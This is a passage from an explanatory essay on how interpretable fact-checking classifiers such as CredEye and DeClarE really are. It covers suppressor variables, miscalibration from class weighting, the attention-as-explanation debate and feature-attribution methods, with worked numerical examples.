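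Wilming and colleagues also analyse the case where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is −*cs*₁/*s*₂, where *c* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal standard deviations, the suppressor's weight is 80% as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign. If the informative feature's noise has twice the standard deviation of the suppressor's, it is 160% as large.

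*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose baseline differs between men and women. A model diagnoses the disease better if it subtracts the baseline, so it needs a weight for sex even if the disease is equally common in both. The paper concludes that such cases refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

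Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the words it highlights and checking whether the model gets worse. "Archive" would pass this test, because without it the classifier could no longer correct for the menu and would misclassify some confirmations as debunkings. Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor counts as important under two common versions of the test, one that sets the feature's weight to zero and one that shuffles its values among the examples.

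The test correctly shows that the classifier uses the word. But Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that faithfulness is not enough for the purposes people want explanations for, such as checking a model against an expert's knowledge. They also question the idea of a model "basing its decision" on a feature. If a website adds the menu to its pages, both counts go up by one and the classifier's output doesn't change, because the classifier uses "archive" to cancel the menu's effect.

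Haufe's remedy replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output across the data. In the table, the output is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the counts of "archive" are 1, 0, 1, 0, so the covariance is zero. For "rumor" it is 0.25. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this idea to more complex models.

Another approach is to transform the features before training so they are no longer correlated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tested several such transformations on the two-feature problem and found that only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

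CredEye could colour words by their covariance with the score, but the words' values would then no longer add up to that score. Readers would learn which words generally go with high scores, but would no longer see exactly how much each word contributed to the score they were given.

It is unknown how many of CredEye's coloured words are suppressors. The analyses above use small artificial problems, and Popat and colleagues list only the top words for each stance. "Display" and "marital", both on the "support" list, could be suppressors, signs of a topic, or chance associations.

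### Why "games" counts in a claim's favour

The green words in the Italy example, "follow", "keep" and "games", probably have some relationship with the label. If "games" occurs in 4% of the texts that confirm a claim and 2% of those that debunk one, a classifier whose only feature was that word would give it a weight of ln[(0.04/0.96)/(0.02/0.98)], or +0.71.

Many things could produce these percentages. Sports stories on fact-checking sites may be true more often than stories about miracle cures. Confirmations may quote more match reports, or a few long articles about the Olympics may have ended up in the training data. The weight would be +0.71 in every case, because training weights words by how much they help to predict the label, whatever the reason.

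Lipton describes a medical example, from Caruana and colleagues, in which the reason is known. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. In the data they did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. Asthma therefore predicted survival, but it would be a bad reason to send a patient home. If a hospital used the model to decide who gets intensive treatment, patients with asthma would lose the extra care that had lowered their risk, and the prediction would fail.

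"Hoax" differs from "games" in meaning. Someone who calls a story a hoax is asserting that it is false, and a reader can ask whether that person is in a position to know. The classifier has no access to this meaning. It gives large weights to both "hoax" and "now live" because each was much more common on one side of the training data. Red words tend to make sense to readers because people who debunk stories say that the stories are false, not because the method identifies reasons to doubt them.

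This also makes the green words easy to exploit. Lipton points out that people can improve their credit rating by asking for a higher credit limit, which lowers their debt ratio without making them any better at repaying loans. Similarly, the publisher of a hoax could add "additional information" and "coverage", both on the "support" list, to a page. The stance classifier would then be more likely to label the page as supporting the hoax, although a low trustworthiness value would limit the effect.

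### How far a word is from the verdict

CredEye colours both stance features and listed style words, but its developers attribute the shades to a single classifier. A stance word's weight changes the log-odds that a snippet supports the claim, while a style word's weight changes the log-odds that the claim is true, given the article. If the shades do use both sets of weights, the shade of a stance word cannot be compared with that of a style word.

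Stance words also have further to go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "hoax" occurs in one of an article's top five snippets:

1. The snippet's log-odds of refuting the claim are 1.4, of which "hoax" contributes 1.2. The refute probability is 0.80, and would be 0.55 without the word.
2. The article's refute score is the average over five snippets, so the word raises it by 0.25/5, or 0.05.
3. The credibility classifier multiplies the refute score by a weight of, say, −5. The word therefore lowers the article's log-odds by 0.25, for example from −0.25 to −0.50, and the article score from 0.44 to 0.38.
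4. The article's share of the total source trustworthiness determines how much of this 0.06 reaches the credibility score. If the website has 0.9 of a total of 1.5, the word lowers the final score by about 0.036. If it has 0.1 of 1.5, the figure is 0.004.

The word has the same weight and would have the same shade in both cases, but its effect on the verdict differs by a factor of nine. A more useful display would delete each word, rerun the whole calculation and colour the word by the change in the final score. With models this simple, this would take little computation. The changes would no longer add up exactly, because the calculation passes through probabilities twice, but they would relate to the score the reader sees.

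The 2017 paper gives some idea of how much each part of the system matters. Popat and colleagues trained versions of the model with different combinations of style features, stance scores and source trustworthiness:

| Parts included | Macro-averaged accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | 68.97 | 0.76 |
| Style | 69.07 | 0.75 |
| Style and source | 71.34 | 0.77 |
| Style and stance | 73.76 | 0.81 |
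| Stance and source | 79.67 | 0.86 |
| All three | 82.00 | 0.88 |

The developers present language style as CredEye's distinguishing characteristic, but removing it from the full model lowers performance by only 2.3 points, compared with 8.2 for source trustworthiness and 10.7 for stance. With style included, the model gets about 95 more of the 4,856 claims right.

How much each part adds also depends on which parts are already included. Source trustworthiness adds 2.3 points to style alone but 10.7 points to stance alone. This makes sense, because knowing that a website is reliable is not much use unless you also know which side it takes.

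These are averages over thousands of claims, and style may still decide an individual verdict. But they suggest that a reader who studies only the coloured words will miss a good deal. The trustworthiness number next to each snippet will often matter more than the colours, though it is less eye-catching.

### Evidence that always agrees

Because CredEye shows only snippets that agree with its verdict, readers can't use the balance of the evidence to judge how secure the verdict is. Suppose ten articles come from equally trusted websites, and six score 0.8 and four score 0.1. The average is 0.52, so the verdict is "true" and up to six supporting snippets appear. If one of the six had scored 0.5 instead, the average would be 0.49 and the verdict would be "false". The screen would then show refuting snippets instead of supporting ones, mostly from the four articles that were hidden before.

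When the verdict is wrong, the snippets may even come from rebuttals, which usually repeat the claim before rejecting it. The sentence "Solar panels drain the sun's energy, experts say" overlaps heavily with the solar claim and contains no debunking vocabulary, so the stance classifier might well label it as support. If CredEye's verdict were "true", it could then present this sentence as evidence for the claim, even though the article it came from goes on to debunk it. The only hint would be the article's low credibility score next to the snippet.

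There is a case for the filter, since the snippets are meant to explain the verdict and passages on the other side do not. Those passages also take up space, and showing the satirical article next to its rebuttal may give the satire more attention than it deserves. But the hidden articles still affect the score, and a short line such as "four articles disagreed" could acknowledge them.

### What a score of 0.7 means

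Because the contrary evidence is hidden, readers rely mainly on the score to judge how sure the system is. They would naturally take a credibility score of 0.7 to mean that about 70% of claims with that score are true. A model is well calibrated if this holds at every score. Popat and colleagues report accuracy, AUC, precision, recall and F1, but not calibration. The AUC of 0.88 doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

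CredEye's scores are likely to be too high for claims like those on Snopes. Its training penalises mistakes on true claims 2.8 times as heavily as mistakes on false ones, so the 1,277 true claims count as much as the 3,579 false ones. Training therefore works as if half of all claims were true, when the real share is 26.3%.

A logistic regression with this penalty learns odds that are 2.8 times too high. To undo this, one divides the odds by 2.8. If *s* is the score, the corrected probability is *s*/(*s* + 2.8(1 − *s*)):

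| Score | Corrected probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |

CredEye gives a Snopes-type claim with a score of 0.7 the verdict "true", but by this correction the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. The correction is only a rough guide because it assumes a single ideal classifier. CredEye trains its classifier on noisy labels and averages the outputs over many articles, and averaging tends to pull scores towards the middle.

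Medical statisticians have measured the same effect. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant. Their data covered 3,369 tumours, about 20% of them malignant. They trained models on the original data and on data balanced by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating artificial malignant ones. All the models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80.

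Balancing made the probabilities much too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the average error in the log-odds, which is zero for a perfect model and negative when the probabilities are too high. It was about 0.05 for the models without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those with it. The log-odds of malignancy in the training data were about −1.44, so the error was roughly what we would expect from the change in proportions. The same reasoning gives an expected error of −ln 2.8, or −1.03, for Popat's penalty.

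They did not test penalties like Popat's, but duplicating the rarer cases has almost the same effect on a logistic regression as weighting them more heavily. The evidence for other kinds of model is more mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites a review that found that the effects of resampling and unequal penalties vary with context.

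Balancing helps catch the rarer class when the cut-off is 0.5. Without it, the ovarian model detected only about 30% of malignant tumours. But lowering the cut-off to the proportion of malignant cases, 0.192, worked about as well as balancing and did not change the probabilities. CredEye's developers could have done the same with a cut-off of about 0.26. They could also have kept the penalty and corrected the constant afterwards, another remedy that van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested.

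The balanced scores may still suit some users. The right correction depends on what share of the claims users enter are true. For ordinary news headlines, half or more of which are true, a score based on an even mix of true and false claims may be more accurate than one based on the Snopes mix. A tool could ask the user to estimate the share of true claims, or at least state which mix it assumes.

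### The case for simple models

A linear model may still be easier to understand than a complicated one. Lipton's paper, though sceptical, usefully splits the vague idea of a transparent model into three properties. Simulatability means a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means each input and weight has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means we understand how the training procedure behaves.

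CredEye's models are transparent in some respects but not others. The style lists in the 2017 model contain 9,189 entries, 8,770 of them words that express subjectivity or bias, which is too many weights for anyone to keep in mind. Lipton concludes that very large linear models may be less transparent than small neural networks. But a 60-word snippet has at most 60 distinct words and 59 distinct pairs of adjacent words, so a person with a calculator could check its stance score. The weight for "hoax" is intuitive, unlike the weight for "now live".

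Lipton says that training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution. This holds for the L2-penalized stance classifier. With an L1 penalty and perfectly correlated features, the predictions are still unique, but the weights, which a reader would see as colours, are not.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a more formal defence. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions are computationally easier to answer. It proves that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

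We can ask how many features would have to be removed to change the answer. Suppose a text has contributions of −1.8, −0.9, −0.4 and +0.6 and a constant of +0.1, for a total of −2.4. The fewest removals that make the total positive can be found by removing the most negative contributions first. Removing −1.8 leaves −0.6, and then removing −0.9 gives +0.3, so the answer is two. In a neural network, the effect of removing one word can depend on which others remain, so a program may have to try a huge number of combinations to find the smallest set.

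The definition covers only how hard it is for a computer to answer a question, not whether the answer helps anyone. A computer can easily work out that removing "archive" changes the score, but that answer is still misleading about rumours. Haufe and colleagues accept that simple models can make some interpretations easier, for example because a model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer features to investigate. But they argue that nobody can interpret the weights, however few, without knowing how the features relate to each other in the data.

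Simple models may also be more accurate when conditions change. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear model with a flexible one that has also learned a nonlinear pattern from the training data. In the paper's simplified setting, the linear model makes smaller errors in a new environment if less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over. Suppose the pattern has a strength of 1 in training and 0.4 in the new setting. The flexible model applies it at full strength and is off by 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36. The linear model ignores it and is off by 0.4, for a squared error of 0.16. If 0.8 of the pattern carried over, the flexible model would have the smaller squared error, 0.04 compared with 0.64 for the linear model.

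This is relevant to a system that learns from Snopes and then judges whatever people type in. But Lin and colleagues stress that the argument does not hold when the unstable pattern is itself linear. The link between "now live" and true claims is such a pattern, because it is a weight on a single feature.

Because the model is linear, a developer who suspects the phrase "now live" can look up its weight, set it to zero and recalculate every score. Retraining without the phrase is less certain to help, because other news-website boilerplate may pick up its weight.

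## DeClarE: highlights taken from attention, and the tests of attention

A neural network has no list of weights where a developer could look up "now live". *DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018), short for "Debunking Claims with Interpretable Evidence", replaced the stance classifier, the word lists and the trustworthiness formula with one network that learns from labelled claims and the articles found for them. The interpretable part is a set of attention weights, which determine how much each word's internal representation counts when the network averages them. The developers colour the words of a snippet by these weights.

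### How the network scores a claim

DeClarE starts with a web search, as CredEye does, and keeps the most relevant 100-word snippet of each article. Relevance is the share of the claim's words that occur in the snippet, multiplied by a measure of how similar the two texts are in meaning. DeClarE discards articles that score below 0.5.

The network represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, called an embedding. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so what the network learns from snippets with "hoax" partly carries over to "bogus", which CredEye would treat as an unrelated feature. The developers used ready-made embeddings derived from Wikipedia and did not change them during training.

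A bidirectional LSTM then processes the snippet forwards and backwards. At each word it updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that combines the current word with the words already processed. It then joins the two states for each word into one.

Attention determines how much each hidden state counts. For word *k*, the network calculates a score from the word's embedding **a**ₖ and the average embedding **c** of the claim's words:

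*s*ₖ = tanh(**u**·**a**ₖ + **v**·**c** + *b*)

Training sets **u**, **v** and *b*, and the tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

αₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all words *j* in the snippet)

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. Here is a three-word example with invented numbers, for two different claims:

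| Word | Word's part (**u**·**a**ₖ) | Weight if the claim's part (**v**·**c** + *b*) is 0 | Weight if the claim's part is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sketchy | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| evidence | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| found | −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

When the claim's part is 0, "sketchy" has a score of tanh(1.0) = 0.76, and exp(0.76) is 2.14. The exponentials for the other two words are 1.59 and 0.82, so the weight of "sketchy" is 2.14/4.55, or 0.47.

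Popat and colleagues call this attention "claim-specific", but under their formulas the claim adds the same amount to every word's score before the tanh. This can flatten or sharpen the weights, as in the last column, but it can't change the order of the words. The embeddings are also fixed, so if "sketchy" outranks "evidence" in one snippet, it does so in every snippet and for every claim. An extra layer between the tanh and the softmax would remove this restriction, but the paper doesn't describe one.

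The tanh also limits how much attention the network can concentrate on one word. The largest possible ratio between two weights is *e*², or about 7.4, so no word in a 100-word snippet can have more than about 7% of the total. A display that shades higher weights darker could easily make a word with 3% look decisive.

The network averages the hidden states using these weights and joins the result to a source embedding, a short list of numbers that it learns for each website. For PolitiFact claims, it also adds an embedding for the speaker. Two more layers turn the combined values into an article score. The credibility score is the unweighted average of the article scores.

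In CredEye, a website's trustworthiness determines how much its article counts. In DeClarE, the website affects the article's own score, so a story in National Report that supports a claim can get a low score and count against it, which CredEye's formula does not allow. But DeClarE represents each website by an embedding of eight numbers, which mean nothing to a reader, unlike a trustworthiness of 0.7. When Popat and colleagues plotted these embeddings in two dimensions, National Report and other fake-news sites lay apart from CNN and the New York Times. This suggests that the network learned something sensible about websites, but such a plot wouldn't fit next to a snippet.

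### Accuracy with and without attention

The developers compared DeClarE with the feature-based model from 2017 on 4,341 Snopes claims and 3,568 PolitiFact claims. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| Model | Snopes macro F1 | Snopes AUC | PolitiFact macro F1 | PolitiFact AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based model | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Plain network (no attention, no source embeddings) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
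| Plain network with attention | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Plain network with source embeddings | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Full DeClarE | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The older model is better on Snopes and clearly worse on PolitiFact. Popat and colleagues think DeClarE's main advantage is that it doesn't need hand-made features or word lists, which should help it in new domains. The PolitiFact result fits that view, since coverage of politicians' statements may not use words like "hoax" and "rumor", which the older stance classifier depends on. Two networks that used only the text of the claim reached 0.63 and 0.64 on PolitiFact, so web evidence didn't help the older model there.

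Attention improves DeClarE's performance only slightly. It raises macro F1 from 0.78 to 0.79 on Snopes and leaves it at 0.66 on PolitiFact, though AUC improves by 0.02 on both. The text of the claim enters the network only through the attention weights, so the version without attention scores snippets with no access to the claim. In that version, the claim affects only what the search returns and which snippets the software extracts, yet performance is nearly as good.

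### Four highlighted snippets

To support the statement that attention makes the model transparent, the developers present a table of four claims with a coloured snippet for each. In one, Barbara Boxer, a Democratic senator, claims that "Fiorina's plan would mean slashing Social Security and Medicare." DeClarE's verdict was "false". The highlights in the snippet, which comes from the New York Times, include "barely true" and "sketchy evidence".

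These highlights make sense, and they can also show a reader something the developers don't mention, that the evidence is a fact-checker's verdict reported second-hand. The snippet quotes a "Mr Adair" on examples of "barely true" claims. This is presumably Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, and "Barely True" was a PolitiFact rating at the time. Popat and colleagues had removed PolitiFact's own pages from the data, but here the New York Times repeats its verdict.

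The four examples, which DeClarE's developers describe as interesting ones, can't show how often the highlights make sense or whether the highlighted words had much effect on the score. Attention weights also have no sign. CredEye's red and green at least show which way a word counts, but DeClarE colours "sketchy evidence" in a refutation the same way as "documenting reports" in a confirmation, so the reader has to work out the direction from what the words mean.

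### Weight on a position and weight on a word

In a bidirectional LSTM, the hidden state at "true" depends on every other word in the snippet, including the "barely" in front of it, so the attention weight at "true" applies to a mixture of words.

Suppose, to simplify greatly, that each hidden state in the three-word example takes half its content from its own word and a quarter from each of the other two. If the attention weights are 0.47 for "sketchy", 0.35 for "evidence" and 0.18 for "found", the share of "sketchy" in the final average is 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 0.53, or 0.37. The shares of "evidence" and "found" are 0.34 and 0.30. If every hidden state were an equal blend of all three words, each word's share would be a third, whatever the weights.

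DeClarE calculates a word's attention weight from the word's own embedding but applies it to the hidden state, so the weight may not reflect what the hidden state encodes. For example, "true" gets the same weight after "barely" as after "entirely", although its hidden state is different.

### The dispute over attention

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain what a network does. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on tasks such as classifying film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles. They reasoned that attention weights that explain the output faithfully should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should change the output.

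The comparison used gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as a word's input changes, and leave-one-out, which measures how far the output moves when one word is removed. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relationship. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With leave-one-out it was between 0.05 and 0.44. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84.

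Jain and Wallace then took trained networks and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. For one negative film review, which the network scored 0.01, shuffling changed the score by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was". The score was still 0.01, although a reader would draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of highlights.

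The exception was texts that the network classified as showing diabetes, where a few words are very reliable signs and shuffling the weights did change the output. Something similar could be true of DeClarE when a snippet contains a phrase as telling as "barely true". Without such a phrase, DeClarE might have given the snippet the same score with different words highlighted.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the mixing in the earlier layers and tested only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the final layer. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the prediction, although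 the weights were typically spread over ten or fewer sentences.

They next removed items one by one, in order of attention weight, until the prediction changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. Ranking the items by gradient often took fewer. For every network with a layer that mixes information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. When an LSTM-like layer had mixed information across the whole text, they often had to remove a large part of the text. They needed fewer removals when the layer mixed only close neighbours, and far fewer when there was no mixing, where attention did as well as gradients or better.

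This is good evidence that mixing is a large part of the problem. It suggests that removing the LSTM would make DeClarE's highlights more trustworthy but its verdicts somewhat less accurate. In Serrano and Smith's tests, networks with one attention layer over all the words were three to six percentage points less accurate without a mixing layer.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention agrees poorly with other measures but object to the experiments with altered weights. A network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, but Jain and Wallace altered the weights independently of those parameters. They also searched for new weights separately for each text. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights and only one output score, so, unsurprisingly, many combinations give the same score. Wiegreffe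 and Pinter add that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

They propose tests of their own, starting with whether a network needs attention at all. They forced all the weights to be equal and trained the network again:

| Task | F1 with learned attention | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
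| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and drop the last two tasks from the debate. They call the film review sentences, where the difference is 0.009, borderline. Attention improves DeClarE's result on Snopes by about the same amount, 0.01. The comparison is rough, because the measures differ and the developers don't say how the plain network combines its hidden states. But if DeClarE hardly needs its attention weights to reach its verdicts, the weights are unlikely to be the main reason for those verdicts.

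Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests supports attention. They took the attention weights that an LSTM had learned and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, the simple network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even for a model that doesn't combine information across words.

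Finally, they trained whole networks to imitate the original outputs while using attention weights as different as possible from the originals. This partly worked. On IMDb, one such network had an F1 of 0.906 with weights that differed from the originals by well over half the maximum possible amount. But the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found for each text separately, and the simple network usually did badly when given them. On the diabetes dataset, its F1 fell to 0.503.

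Both sides can be right. Attention weights seem to pick out words that are useful for the task, so the highlights are often plausible and may help a reader find the important passage. But they don't establish that the network gave its verdict because of those words. The DeClarE paper says that the weights show how the model's focus affects its decisions, which is more than the highlights support.

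None of the three papers tests DeClarE. The networks they study classify one text or compare two, while DeClarE averages scores over several articles and calculates its attention weights from word embeddings, not hidden states. Much of the testing would be simple, such as setting the weights equal, retraining with different random seeds to see whether the highlights stay the same, and shuffling the weights.

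In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) tested a design close to DeClarE's. Two LSTMs decide whether one sentence follows from another, with attention weights that depend on the other sentence. They compared these weights with the words that people had highlighted as reasons. They also scored each word by its similarity to the words in the other sentence, and used the highlights from this rule of thumb as a reference. With cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9, people's highlights matched the reference with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.65, and attention with 0.52 to 0.57, where chance is 0.5. So in this network the attention weights were not even very plausible.

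### Highlights that don't depend on attention

A developer who distrusts attention can calculate highlights in other ways. Sun, whose doctoral thesis covers several kinds of explanation, lists the main families. Most are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a finished model without changing it:

- Perturbation methods delete or mask words and measure how the output changes. Leave-one-out is the simplest.
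- Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as blank padding, to the real one.
- Surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one text.
- Shapley methods, including the widely used SHAP, average a word's effect over all the combinations of other words to which it could be added.

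These methods can disagree even about a tiny model. In the classifier from the PolitiFact example, "true" contributes +0.5, "not" contributes −0.3, and the pair "not true" contributes another −1.7, for a total of −1.5. Now treat the two words as the inputs:

| Method | "not" | "true" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2.0 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| Shapley | −1.15 | −0.35 | −1.5 |

Without "true", the total would be −0.3, so the word's leave-one-out score is −1.2. Adding "true" first changes the total by +0.5, and adding it after "not" changes it by −1.2, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.35. The word's own feature weight is +0.5. All three values are correct, but they measure different things.

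### Which method does best depends on the test

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared highlights from attention, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. They used two language models, BERT and BART, on a dataset of sentence pairs and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims with evidence.

They also compared three units of highlighting: single words, pairs of words with one in the claim and one in the evidence, and pairs of longer spans. Unlike single words, pairs can show which parts of the claim and evidence correspond. In a FEVER example from Sun's thesis, single-word highlights mark "Rodney" as important but don't show that the "Rodney" in the claim corresponds to the "Rodney" in the evidence. DeClarE has the same weakness because it highlights words in the article without linking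 them to anything in the claim.

| Property | What the test measures | Which unit did best |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does masking the highlighted text change the output? | Single words, in 7 of 12 comparisons |
| Sufficiency | Is the output the same with only the highlighted text? | Pairs of spans, in 7 of 12 |
| Agreement with people | Do the highlights match those of human annotators? | Pairs of words or spans |
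| Simulatability | Do the highlights help another model predict the output? | Pairs of spans, in 9 of 12 |
| Complexity | Are the scores concentrated on a few items? | Single words and pairs of spans, about equal |

No calculation method did best on every measure either. Attention and Shapley values did better than Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness. Integrated Gradients agreed best with human annotators on FEVER and gave the most helpful span pairs for predicting the model's output. Attention produced the most concentrated scores for BERT. Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between the highlights that most influence the model and those that people find natural.

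The result for single words on FEVER is the most worrying for tools like DeClarE. The highlighted words had an average precision of 52% to 61% against human annotations, while randomly chosen words got 63% for BERT and 61% for BART. All six combinations of model and method scored below the random baseline. The annotators had marked relations between spans, and the researchers extracted single words from these, which may put single-word highlights at some disadvantage.

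One weakness of such tests is that nobody knows what the correct highlights are. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) address this by building cases where they do know. For example, a language model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, and the researchers give it a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and good highlights should show this. Other cases have two passages, and the highlights should show which one the model used.

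They tested four methods on five language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The methods were leave-one-out (which they call feature ablation), Integrated Gradients, attention from the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. A modern language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. MechLight searches all the layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and highlights the words that head gives weight to.

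MechLight did best overall. With two passages, its top five highlights removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, feature ablation did slightly better (19.8% against 16.5%) but varied a lot between models and datasets. Integrated Gradients and last-layer attention helped little in either case, even though both do well on the usual faithfulness tests.

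Sun and colleagues also measured how well each method finds the exact answer word, using the reciprocal of the word's rank, so 1 is perfect and 0.33 means third place. With one contradictory passage, MechLight had a median of 0.345 and Integrated Gradients 0.310, ahead of feature ablation with 0.175. Attention had a mean of 0.147. Integrated Gradients is therefore quite good at finding the word "Ankara" in the passage but poor at showing whether the model relied on the passage.

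MechLight's highlights are also attention weights, so attention can be a useful source of highlights. But it matters which weights a tool displays, and DeClarE has only one set.

All four methods got worse as the passages grew longer. Given two long passages, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one and the attention-based methods the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. A fact-checking tool that feeds several articles to a language model could therefore highlight the wrong article because of its position. It is unclear how much of this applies to today's much larger models, where the researchers think a single attention head may give a less complete picture.

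### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) argues that better methods may not be enough. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if a text's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that text and its average output for a baseline, such as a blank input. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

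Two models that use the same single feature show the difficulty. Let *x* be the number of sensational words per 100 words in an article. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at *x* = 0 to 0.5 at *x* = 1. Model B's score rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 0.8 at *x* = 0.7, then falls to 0.5 at *x* = 1. For an article with *x* = 1 and a baseline of *x* = 0, any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 under both models. But a few more sensational words would raise A's score and lower B's, so a reader who takes +0.5 to mean "more of this makes the claim more credible" would be wrong about B.

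Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose someone guesses from the attribution alone whether the score would rise or fall. If they are right at least 80% of the time for every model where the score falls, they are right at most 20% of the time for some model where it rises. They would do just as well by ignoring the attribution and guessing "falls" at random 80% of the time.

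The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the text with bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models such as CredEye's individual classifiers don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

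The methods might work on real networks even without a guarantee for every possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether the output was sensitive to a feature and whether it would rise or fall with that feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the simpler tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The theory shows that the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes.

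The experiments did not include text, and the theorem doesn't directly cover the question a fact-checker would usually ask, whether the verdict would change without a certain word, because a word is either present or absent and can't vary by small amounts. *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that give a single attribution to a whole group. These results are an argument for colouring "not true" as one unit.

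Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. One way to do this would be to delete one word at a time, as for CredEye. In DeClarE's data, an average Snopes claim has about seven articles, each with a 100-word snippet, so this would take around 700 runs of a small network. Unlike attention weights, the results would show whether each word raised or lowered the credibility score.

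Single deletions would still miss some important words. In the Boxer snippet, "barely true" and "sketchy evidence" both count against the claim, so the score might hardly change if only one is deleted, and both would look unimportant. A tool could also delete whole phrases and sentences, but the remaining text would sometimes be unlike anything in the training data. Sun and colleagues think this may be one reason why feature ablation gave such variable results.

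## An experiment in which classifiers did as well without reading the claim

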